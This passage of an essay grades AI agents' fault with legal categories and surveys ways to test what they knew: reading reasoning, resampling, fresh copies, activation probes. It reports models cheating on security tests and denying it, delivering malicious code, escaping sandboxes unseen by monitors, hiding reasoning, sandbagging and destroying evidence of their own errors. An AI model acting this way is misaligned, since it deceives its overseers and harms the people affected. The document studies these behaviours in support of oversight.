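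Purpose needs a different example. In this one, the planner made an embarrassing error last week, and the customer's data is the only remaining evidence of it. Destroying that evidence is worth 150 points to the planner, so even if it counts the customer's loss in full, it gains a net 50 points whenever the data disappears. It would delete the backup even if it thought there was only a 5% chance that this was the last copy.

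| Grade | Planner's credence (p) | Credence its evidence supports (e) | Weight on the loss that fits the deletion | If a second copy turns up, has the plan failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.005 | 0.005 | Full | No |
| Negligence | 0.005 | 0.3 | Full | No |
| Recklessness | 0.3 | 0.3 | Below 0.33 | No |
| Knowledge | 0.99 | 0.99 | Below 0.10 | No |
| Purpose | 0.05 | 0.05 | Full, but another gain outweighs it | Yes |

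We can infer something about w from the arithmetic, even though the legal definitions of recklessness and knowledge don't mention it, because a planner's choice to delete despite seeing a 30% risk reflects its priorities. Simons criticized the four grades for ignoring indifference. Here w measures indifference separately and could be recorded next to the grade.

### Purpose or side effect?

The last column of the table comes from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, cite Duff's 1990 definition, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They point out that the definition does not require explicit planning. They therefore argue that even a program that learned by trial and error and just looks up its next action can have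 intentions.

It is hard to check whether a planner chose a plan because it would cause the harm. Under Duff's test of failure, the question is whether the plan has failed if the harm does not happen. If a second copy of the deleted data turns up, the knowing planner, which deleted the data to free disk space, has still achieved its goal. The planner that deleted the data to hide its error has failed, and would presumably look for the second copy.

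Computer scientists have mostly worked from the other direction. They imagine that the harm is guaranteed whatever the planner does, and ask whether it would still bother to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, express this as a comparison of expected values. An agent that does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if

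E[U(a)] ≤ max E[U(a′), with O fixed as it would be under a]

and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. U is the agent's utility, E is the expected value by the agent's own probabilities, and a′ ranges over a "reference set" of other actions. In words, once the agent has O for free, some other action is at least as good.

Suppose the knowing planner gives the loss a weight of 0.05, and, for simplicity, round its 99% estimate up to certainty. Deleting the backup is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 points to it. If the disk space were already free, leaving the backup alone would be worth 10 points. The planner would then not delete it, which means it intends to free the space. If the loss were going to happen anyway, leaving the backup alone would be worth −5 points. The planner would still delete it, so it does not intend the loss.

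The planner hiding its error gets 10 + 150 − 100 = 60 points from deleting. Leaving the backup alone is worth 10 points if the space is guaranteed and 50 if the loss is guaranteed, both less than 60. If both are guaranteed, it is worth 60, so this planner intends both. Guaranteeing sets of outcomes lets the definition handle an agent that has more than one reason to act.

Which outcomes count as intended can depend on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that will impress his girlfriend instead of an equally well-paid job that would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends to earn money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. The same kind of comparison is useful for planners. If the disk also held a temporary cache of the same size, freeing space cannot explain why the planner deleted the backup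 instead, and a reviewer should look for another reason.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, fix two problems with this account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition adds that an intended outcome must be the best one the agent thinks possible. Consider a video app that earns more the longer people watch, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with it running. Falling asleep is the best outcome for the app, so the app would intend the user to "watch" only while asleep, which it cannot influence. It would not intend the viewing that it actually causes by showing addictive videos. Ward and colleagues drop the requirement and also fix outcomes only in particular circumstances:

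E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W]

π is the policy the agent follows and π̂ is an alternative. ΣU is the agent's total utility, Y is a set of outcomes that includes the intended one, and W lists the circumstances in which those outcomes are fixed. Again, no smaller Y or W may satisfy the condition. Agents can therefore intend only what they believe they can affect. In one of the paper's own examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends the payment but not the damage to the car, since he would still light the fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway.

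They also propose a version for outsiders who cannot see an agent's utilities, which treats an outcome as intended if the agent changes its behavior once that outcome is guaranteed. When a user told OpenAI's GPT-4 about a possible heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, it said to call an ambulance and not to try self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

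The same method gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed something besides the outcome it was meant to hold fixed. Anyone who edits a planner's records to test its intentions faces the same problem.

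All of these definitions also depend on how finely outcomes are divided into variables. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side loop, where hitting one man will stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that a person who diverts it intends the man's death if "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are one variable, but not if they are two. Likewise, if "the backup is gone" and "the customer has no data" are one variable, the knowing disk-space planner intends the loss, because that single outcome frees the space.

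*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) sets out a logic in which intending something does not commit an agent to intending everything that follows from it, although the logic does not yet represent beliefs. In practice, the test of failure is a workable way to separate outcomes. If the planner could have got what it wanted while a second copy survived, the space and the loss are separate outcomes. A planner that could not represent a second copy would be harder to judge.

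### How sure is "practically certain"?

Under these definitions, Bob did not intend to destroy the car, and a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance does not intend to kill the passengers. Lawyers would judge the bomber more harshly. They call such foreseen side effects oblique intent, the nearest equivalent in English law to the Code's knowledge grade.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, supplies the missing formula. An agent that intends some outcome Y through action a obliquely intends a side effect X if either of these is true:

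Pr(X | a) > C

Pr(X | a and Y) > C

The probabilities are the agent's own, and C is a threshold for near-certainty, which graders would have to fix in advance, for example at 0.95. Neither condition refers to what the agent wants, except that it has some aim, so this grade is easier to establish than purpose.

The second condition covers plans that are unlikely to succeed. Ashton imagines that the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, so the first condition isn't met, but if the plan works, they will certainly die. On this view the bomber is as guilty as one with a reliable bomb, whereas under the Code's wording he isn't practically certain of causing any deaths.

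Suppose that the planner doesn't have permission to delete the backup, but finds an old password with a 2% chance of working. It is nearly sure that the backup is the only copy of the data, so its credence that trying the password will destroy the data is about 2%. If the password worked, the company would lose 90 points, and the attempt has no value otherwise. I think we should grade the planner by what it expected to happen if the attempt succeeded. Planners can easily make thousands of attempts, so a rule that excused each one for being unlikely to work would be a bad one.

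Small risks add up even when no single deletion is wrong. A planner that makes 1,000 deletions, each with a 0.5% risk, has a better than 99% chance of destroying somebody's only copy. It will gain 10,000 points and expect to lose 500, so the company should still want to use it. Similarly, Simons's lifelong driver is sure to have a blameless accident eventually. The definitions therefore have to apply to each decision separately. The total risk still matters when the company decides whether to pay for a better backup system.

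*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) also defines direct intent, which corresponds to purpose. The agent must have had a choice, must be able to observe the result, must have foreseen that its action could cause it, and must have aimed at it. The last condition is problematic, because an agent counts as having an "implicit" aim if it estimated that some other action was less likely to cause the result.

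Ashton defends this with the example of someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. Such a person can hardly claim they didn't want to cause harm, so the condition works in that case. In the backup example, however, leaving the folder alone is always less likely to destroy the data than deleting it, so the condition, read literally, would make every reckless deletion an intended one and merge three grades into one. The test of failure does not have this problem.

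Ashton's definitions usefully depend on the agent's own beliefs. A bomber whose explosives turn out to be fakes sold by the police has the same intention as one with a real bomb. Likewise, a planner that deletes what it believes is the only copy acts knowingly with regard to the loss, even if a forgotten second copy saves the customer. The company shouldn't trust the planner more because that second copy existed.

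*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds a refinement, measuring expected harm by the agent's own model and relative to a baseline. The relevant probability is then the one the agent assigns to its decision causing a harm that the baseline would have avoided. If the planner believes that the disk is about to fail and destroy the backup, it should assign a lower probability to causing the loss than to the data being lost.

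### What a cheap check reveals

A planner rarely has to choose between deleting and doing nothing. Suppose it can give up 1 point to check the access log first, and that the log always shows whether another copy exists. The planner would then delete the backup if there was another copy and leave it alone otherwise.

At p = 0.3, checking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 points. Deleting without checking is worth 10 − 30w. The planner prefers to skip the check when

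10 − 30w > 6

which means w is below about 0.13. At p = 0.7, checking is worth 2 points and skipping is worth 10 − 70w, so the threshold is about 0.11. In general, skipping beats checking when w is below 0.1 + 0.01/p.

The table compares this with a planner that had no way to check.

| Planner's credence that it is the only copy | With no check available, it deletes if w is below | With a 1-point check available, it skips the check and deletes if w is below |
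|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first row, a planner that fully shares the company's values (w = 1) would delete the backup if it had no way to check, but would check first if it could. It would skip the check only if it estimated the risk at below about 1.1%.

The thresholds in the last column are so close together because checking the log helps the planner only if the result could change its decision. If w is below 0.1, the loss counts for less than the 10 points of disk space, so the planner would delete the backup even if it learned for certain from the log that there was no other copy. At p = 0.3, only planners with w between 0.1 and 0.13 skip the check but would have kept the backup if they had learned there was no other copy.

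So a planner that suspects a serious harm and skips an easy check probably has priorities close to those of a planner that causes the harm knowingly. When no check is available, a reckless planner might still give the loss a third of its proper weight. The similarity between skipping an easy check and causing harm knowingly fits the survey participants who didn't punish knowing harm much more than reckless harm, and it gives a version of Sarch's argument about the executive who refuses an investigation. Most planners that skip the check here would still act if they had better information, like the medical robot that knew about the patient's allergy.

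The conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of which will often be false. One is that the planner thought of checking the log. If it did not, skipping the check is not evidence about w, and the planner may have been reckless about the backup but only negligent about the check.

The calculation also assumes that the planner's beliefs about checking match the figures used. If the planner believed that checking would lose it 5 points, perhaps because it would have to wake an engineer, the threshold at p = 0.3 would rise from 0.13 to 0.27. If it believed that the log would reveal a missing copy only half the time, the threshold would be 0.17. A real model may not compare expected values, or may have no stable probability estimate to put into the formula.

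The most interesting assumption concerns the 10 points. A planner that counts the customer's loss in full, but values both the disk space and its own time at more than 7.5 times what the company does, will also skip the check at p = 0.3. It makes the same choices as a planner with w below 0.13, so a reviewer cannot tell from a single decision whether it undervalues the customer's loss or overvalues finishing the task. Anthropic's "overeager" agent sounds more like the second. A reviewer could distinguish the two by watching the planner in a situation where the customer's data is at risk but there is no task to finish.

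### Why refuse free information?

The reckless planner skips the check because it costs something. If checking were free, the planner would have no such reason. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never lowers its expected value by looking at free information before it decides:

E[max E(U | a, X)] ≥ max E(U | a)

X is what the agent might learn, and each maximum is over its possible actions a. On the left, the agent learns X before choosing, while on the right it chooses without learning X. Whatever X turns out to be, the agent can still do what it would have done without learning it, so its best choice after learning is at least as good. That remains true when we average over everything it might have learned.

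A planner that gives the loss a weight of 0.05 would delete the backup whatever the log showed, so it gains nothing from a free check of the log. But it also has no reason to refuse one. If it does refuse, as Carl would have refused the mechanic's free check, something other than low concern for the customer must explain the refusal.

One possible explanation is a penalty for knowing. Suppose the company takes 20 points from a planner that deletes data it knows to be the only copy, and takes nothing if it didn't know. The planner's credence that the backup is the only copy is 0.3, and its weight on the loss is still 0.05. Deleting without looking is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 points. If the planner looks, 70% of the time it finds another copy, deletes the backup and gets its 10 points. Otherwise, the penalty makes it leave the backup alone. Looking is therefore worth 7 points, so the planner would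 give up as many as 1.5 points to avoid looking.

Jewell, who never looked into the void in the trunk, faced a similar calculation. A developer could create the same incentive by accident, for instance by penalizing a planner for transcripts in which it admits knowing that data was irreplaceable and then deletes it. The planner might learn to leave such data alone, but it might also learn not to look, or to look and not write down what it found. If the company instead applies the 20-point penalty whenever the data is lost, whether or not the planner knew, deleting without looking is worth only 2.5 points, while looking is still worth 7.

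Good's theorem assumes that the agent expects to update its beliefs sensibly and that looking changes nothing except what the agent knows. A failure of either assumption could also explain a refusal to look. A planner might avoid a file because opening it would alert someone, or because a company rule requires it to stop and wait for approval once it knows that customer data is involved. That rule in effect penalizes the planner for knowing, though nobody intended it to.

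Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a score for how easily a company could have learned a fact, which could be adapted to planners:

s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

T is the time a check takes, τ is a reference time that depends on the context, and ε is the check's error rate. If the reference time is an hour, a one-minute log check with a 2% error rate scores 0.96, while waiting a day for the customer to reply scores about 0.04. Perrier treats deliberately skipping a check that scores close to 1 as evidence of willful blindness, if the company already thought the fact highly probable.

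The score leaves out the condition about probability, which is still needed because a planner that ran every quick, reliable check, even on things it had no reason to doubt, would never finish anything. The score is a better measure of how easily a planner could have known something than of whether it avoided knowing. To judge avoidance, we still need p, and preferably some sign that the planner steered away from the answer.

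### Careful compared with whom?

Negligence depends on e, the credence that the evidence supports, and evidence supports different conclusions for different readers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner run into this with their measure of blame. The degree to which an agent is to blame for an outcome, because it did a rather than a′, is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where δ is how much more likely a made the outcome, c is the cost of each action, and N sets how far costs excuse. Compare deleting the backup at once with checking first, which costs 1 point more, and let N be 10. Checking removes the risk, so δ is just the probability that this was the only copy. With the negligent planner's own credence of 0.005, its blame is 0.0045. With the 0.3 that its evidence supported, it is 0.27, or 60 times as much.

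They say the agent's own probability is sometimes the wrong one to use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is safe, and a doctor may sincerely believe a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In such cases they would use the probability the agent should have had, and they leave it to the user to decide what that is.

Suppose the planner has read 4,000 lines of server logs and still believes 0.5%. A careful office worker given the same logs would glance at the folder's name and date and also conclude 0.5%. A good systems administrator would notice the copying errors and conclude 30%. Another planner of equal ability would match fragments from three different logs and conclude 90%. The planner was negligent by the standard of the administrator or the other planner, but by the office worker's standard it had an accident.

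Criminal and civil law usually start from the reasonable person. Rane stresses that this is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. The distinction matters for models trained on ordinary human writing, since imitating it well might only make them average. But the reasonable person is too forgiving a standard for a planner that can read 4,000 lines in seconds. The company probably gave it the job for that reason, so it would be odd to excuse it because a person would have stopped reading.

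An expert standard fits better, and the law already applies one to professionals and manufacturers. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1973 American case that held a manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", and they would hold AI developers to the same standard. Human experts can also tell a court or a reviewer what they would have noticed. But planners' abilities are uneven. A planner might outperform every administrator at reading logs and still miss something an intern would find obvious. Ashton points out that people can judge what other people should know because they share so much experience, and that nobody can assume an algorithm shares it.

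Comparing the planner with another of equal ability avoids excusing a superhuman planner for being only as careful as a human. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. If none of them would have connected the error report with the backup, a planner measured against its copies would not count as negligent, however obvious the connection was to everyone else. The comparison would therefore have to include different models, and specialists would have to run it. *Acting with AI* (2026) objects that most judges and juries lack the machine-learning expertise to decide whether an AI's output was reasonable. Its own "Reasonable Agent" standard applies to developers instead. For agents that run for a long time, it calls for confirmation steps before risky actions and logs detailed enough to reconstruct where an agent departed from what the user had delegated.

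A high standard for machines could also spread to people. Ashton reports the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's argument that if human drivers and self-driving cars must meet the same standard, then as the cars improve, almost any accident by a human driver will count as negligent. Ashton thinks this may be justified on the roads, where it would save lives, but sees less benefit in jobs such as trading on an exchange.

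I would hold a planner to the standard of an expert in the relevant job, or to its own demonstrated ability where that is higher. Rerunning the episode can show whether the planner had the capacity to take care, which is Hart's condition. If it connects the error report with the backup in eight reruns out of ten, it had the capacity and lapsed, and a reminder or a second pass might be enough. If it never makes the connection, it should not be deleting backups, and the question becomes whether whoever gave it the job took enough care.

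A rule based on demonstrated ability gives developers a reason not to find out what their planners can do, much as a penalty for knowing gives a planner a reason not to open the log. Mukherjee and Chang cite a product-liability rule that removes most of this incentive for developers by making a seller liable for whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

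## What evidence could show which grade applies?

Courts cannot observe a state of mind, so they infer it from circumstances, such as what a person had been told, what they stood to gain and how they behaved afterwards. The Supreme Court decided that Pentalpha had avoided learning about SEB's patent partly because the Court could think of no other reason for withholding information from the lawyer. The inference was good, but nobody could test it by repeating the events without the threat of a lawsuit to see whether Pentalpha would act differently.

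A reviewer can come close to that test with a planner by rerunning the episode with one fact changed. They can also interrupt the planner to question it, show its evidence to an instance that has no deadline, or examine the activity inside the network.

No single test can settle the planner's credence, its evidence, its priorities and its goal.

### Reading the chain of thought

If a planner writes that a folder may hold a customer's backups and then deletes it, it is hard to argue that the planner never noticed the risk. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, measures how much a second model, the monitor, can learn from reading a model's reasoning. In one kind of test, the researchers changed something in the model's input and checked whether the monitor could detect its influence on the model. Other tests asked the monitor which steps the model had taken, or whether the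 model's answer would have some property, such as being misleading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that in almost every setting, reading the reasoning was substantially more effective than reading only actions and final outputs.

A missing warning is much weaker evidence of whether a planner noticed a risk than a written one. Suppose half of all planners in this position notice the risk, and those that notice it write a warning 60% of the time. Then 29% of the planners that write no warning have noticed the risk.

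Researchers estimate how much models leave out of their written reasoning by adding hints to questions. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes a replication across eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but they had to write out their reasoning when using a hint took real computation.

Noticing a risk, like using a simple hint, usually takes little reasoning. A planner can suspect that a folder named after a customer holds the customer's data without calculating anything, so it could easily have the suspicion without writing it down. Destroying evidence without alerting a reviewer takes more working out. The chain of thought is therefore probably better at revealing an elaborate purpose than a passing suspicion, which makes it less useful for separating recklessness from negligence.

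Even this advantage is uncertain. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring can fail on tasks the model could not do without written reasoning, although it tested only harmless behavior. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be a fair defense of the model's honesty, since people don't list everything that influenced them either, but the reviewer still lacks the statement they need to assign a grade.

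A reviewer who has the whole record can also misjudge it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasons from whether a particular monitor can use that reasoning to catch a problem. In its security test, a panel of AI judges failed even though it had seen the reference answer. Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the worst of its 2026 incidents, because the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated persuaded the monitor too.

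### Asking the planner

A reviewer can cut off the record at any point, insert a question and see how the model answers. This is like stopping the contractor on his way to the excavator and asking whether anyone is in the building, except that the reviewer can ask a hundred copies of the model and vary the question.

A model's account of its conduct can depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The answer can also depend on who the model expects to read it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. A model may also deny what it did. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested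 for cheating cheated* (2026), all five models in one set of security tests cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Honest answers can also mislead, because a question can introduce a thought the planner didn't have before. A planner that never considered backups will probably say "yes" if someone asks whether the folder might contain them. That answer helps to establish negligence because it shows what the planner could have worked out, but recklessness depends on what the planner was aware of when it acted, which the answer doesn't show. Simons raised the same difficulty about the driver changing a CD.

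This difficulty has arisen in practice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that several models continued an attack in situations where, when questioned separately, they said it would harm real people. The models may have been aware of the harm and continued anyway, or they may have recognised it only when asked.

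A careful reviewer would ask open questions before pointed ones, and would give more weight to a risk the planner raises unprompted than to one it acknowledges only when the reviewer suggests it.

### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

Negligence requires a standard for what the planner should have noticed. One way to set this standard is to show the planner's evidence to new instances of the same model that have no task to finish.

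The planner that read 4,000 lines of server logs estimated a 0.5% chance that it was deleting the only copy. If the reviewer gives the same logs to twenty new instances of the planner, asks each for its own estimate, and most answer about 30%, then the planner evidently had the ability and the information to see the risk, but something about its situation kept it from doing so.

The reviewer learned this just by comparing two estimates from a system that reads logs better than they do, without having to understand the logs. Most other ways of checking a plan become less reliable as the planner becomes more capable than its reviewer, but this comparison uses the planner's own ability as the standard.

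Anthropic showed separate instances of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incidents, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model's own reasoning had included a clear statement of this for only 1% of its actions.

That gap overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had to answer the question, while the working model could ignore it and did so for 27% of its actions. The comparison is fairer for an internal research model that spent part of its incident investigating whether the internet it could reach was real, and there the gap is smaller but still large. Fresh copies of that model judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be signs of a real system, while the model itself judged 31% that way in its reasoning.

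Removing the context also removes some legitimate evidence. The operators had falsely told these models that they had no internet access, and a reasonable reader would have given that some weight. Evidence that looks real in isolation may look less real to someone who has been told this. It would be better to give the fresh copy everything the planner had been told, with the evidence in its original order, and ask only for a judgment. If the copy still sees the risk, the pressure to finish is a more likely explanation for the planner's mistake.

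If the copies share a blind spot, they will all answer 0.5%, and a negligent planner's mistake will look like an accident. Their agreement shows only that the lapse was not peculiar to this run. The reviewer can also ask a different model or a human specialist, or test the copies on a practice case with a known answer. For example, the reviewer could plant an error report like the real one in a set of test logs and see whether any copy connects it with the backups.

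### Changing one fact

In resampling, a reviewer edits the record to change something that ought to matter under one grade, then reruns it and observes what the planner does. This method does not depend on what the planner says about itself.

In the earlier backup example, deleting the folder gains the company 10 points and destroying the only copy loses it 100. A reviewer could edit the log to state the chance that no other copy exists, then raise that chance step by step until the planner stops deleting. The weight the planner gives the loss is 0.1 divided by the chance at which it stopped. A planner that stops at 10% counts the loss in full, and one that stops at 50% gives it a fifth of its proper weight. One that deletes even when the stated chance is 100% gives it less than a tenth. Real models will not stop so abruptly, but the chance at which deletions become rare would still be informative.

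Adding a second copy of the data can test for purpose, and adding an instant check that uses no resources can test for willful blindness.

A single rerun is weak evidence, because the same model can act differently each time. Even 30 reruns can miss a behavior, since a planner that deletes the folder 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of never deleting it in 30 reruns. A deletion rate of 70% across reruns is very useful for predicting the planner's behavior, but the grade of the original deletion still depends on what the planner had noticed on that occasion.

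Edits can have unintended effects. When Anthropic forced the internal research model to begin its reasoning with a neutral statement, the share of reruns in which it stopped its attack rose from 5.5% to 14%. Some of the increase may be chance, but the result is a good reason to compare every edit with a neutral one of the same length and position.

When a rerun starts partway through a record, the planner also inherits its earlier conduct. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the record, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A reviewer who tested only one position would have misjudged how well the planner follows instructions.

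Järviniemi and colleagues instead edited the summary that a model writes to replace its history during a long job, then let the model continue from the edited version. Each edit looks like something the model learned earlier, and the rest of its information stays consistent. In both approaches, another program has to simulate the responses to the model's later commands, and the model may notice.

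### Reading the activations

A model's activations are the internal numbers it computes while producing text, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Anthropic used two tools for this. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph describing a set of activations, and the other tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a given word.

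In its reasoning for 234 actions, Claude Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the description of its activations included a sign that the environment was real, which the surrounding text did not. The model may have suspected that the environment was real without saying so in its chain of thought. But the autoencoder that produces these descriptions sometimes includes false details, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the model's follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

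Lie detectors are a more specialized tool. Researchers record a model's activations while it tells the truth and while it lies, then train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart. A probe might distinguish two of the drivers at the Mexican border. If the customs officer asked whether there was probably marijuana in the car, Carl would have to lie to say no, because he thinks there is. Ben has talked himself into believing there is none, so even a perfect lie detector would clear him. Likewise, a probe could help identify a model that conceals what it believes, but it would miss one that had convinced itself through biased reasoning.

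All these methods are hard to validate, because nobody has an independent record of what a planner noticed. One solution is to build cases where the answer is known. In an auditing game, one team prepares models with and without a hidden trait, and another team tries to tell them apart. AISI used such a game in 2025 to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A similar game for grading fault could include planners trained to overlook a risk and others trained to notice it and proceed anyway. Success would be encouraging, though a trait that researchers train into a model may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises by accident.

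### Matching tests to grades

The table lists the test that seems most useful for each grade. It also includes accident and willful blindness because a reviewer will need to rule them in or out.

| Grade | Question | Best test | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Did the evidence point to the harm at all? | Show it to fresh copies and to different models | They may all share a blind spot |
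| Negligence | Would the planner have seen the risk without the task in the way? | Compare its estimate with those of fresh copies | It may have noticed the risk without writing it down |
| Recklessness | Had it noticed the risk when it acted? | Find the line in its reasoning, then vary the risk in reruns | Missing reasoning, or a warning that played no part in the decision |
| Willful blindness | Did it avoid finding out? | Offer a free, instant check | It may have another reason to refuse, such as a rule that would make it stop |
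| Knowledge | Was it practically certain? | Compare the probability in its reasoning with its answers at a paused point | Answers change with the wording and the expected reader |
| Purpose | Has its plan failed if the harm doesn't happen? | Prevent the harm in reruns and see whether it tries again | The edit may change more than the harm |

If a planner is told that the harm is certain and still goes ahead, that doesn't show it knew this when it first acted. The test shows what the planner would do if it knew, which matters a great deal for deciding whether to trust it with another job.

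### Is the reasoning becoming less useful?

Most of these tests rely at some point on what the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described reading a model's written reasoning as a promising way to check for an intent to misbehave, but warned that the method might be fragile. Evidence since then mostly supports the warning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their written reasoning when told to. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It examined two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing its reasoning down, and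 how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and training on text written by other models could increase the second.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) supports caution. Across 12 models, the relationship between controlling the reasoning and being hard to monitor depended on the form of control and the monitoring test. The link between pretraining and unwritten reasoning seems better supported. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated and asks the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

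AISI reported similar trends in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes. The best earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

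AISI also told models to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

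These trends probably matter most for grading at the top of the scale. Even older planners did not need 40 minutes of silent reasoning to suspect that a folder held backups, so the absence of a written suspicion was already weak evidence that they had none. But it may be becoming less certain that a long, deliberate plan to cause harm would leave a trail. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and a purpose that left no trail would be a clear example of this problem.

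Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It does not reward the model for satisfying a monitor, since such a reward might teach the model to write whatever monitors approve.

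### When the planner suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort nearly every test in the table. It can make a planner look better or worse than it is, depending on what the planner suspects.

A planner may behave differently if it suspects that someone is judging its conduct, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. An observer who only watched from police cars would conclude that drivers are careful. In the backup example, a planner that suspects it is being judged expects to lose something if it causes the harm, so it behaves as if it gave the customer's loss more weight than it does.

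Järviniemi and colleagues compared models in 100 simulated security exercises. Claude Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not rule out that this suspicion explained some of the drop.

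Even the measured rate of suspicion depends on the method. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment test. The 2% figure may omit suspicions that the model never wrote down, while the question itself may have prompted some of the suspicions in the 45%.

A planner may instead suspect that its environment is not real. An actor who fires a gun that he reasonably believes is loaded with blanks has disregarded no risk, and his behavior on a film set is weak evidence of how he handles a gun at home. Similarly, a planner that attacks a target it correctly believes is fake may have assigned almost no probability to hurting anyone, so grading it as reckless or knowing may exaggerate its fault. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks is difficult to interpret.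 The attacks were still outside the limits of its task, whatever it believed about the targets.

Some models write "this is only a simulation" about real systems too, so writing it should not automatically excuse a planner. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model writes that it suspects a simulation.

The judgments of fresh copies can help show whether the planner's belief was sincere and reasonable, but only if the original episode was real. In a staged test, a planner that calls its surroundings simulated is right, and fresh copies may well agree with it for good reasons. Their agreement would not show whether the planner reached its conclusion by weighing the evidence or because the conclusion let it continue.

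## Which grades fit the 2026 break-ins by Claude models?

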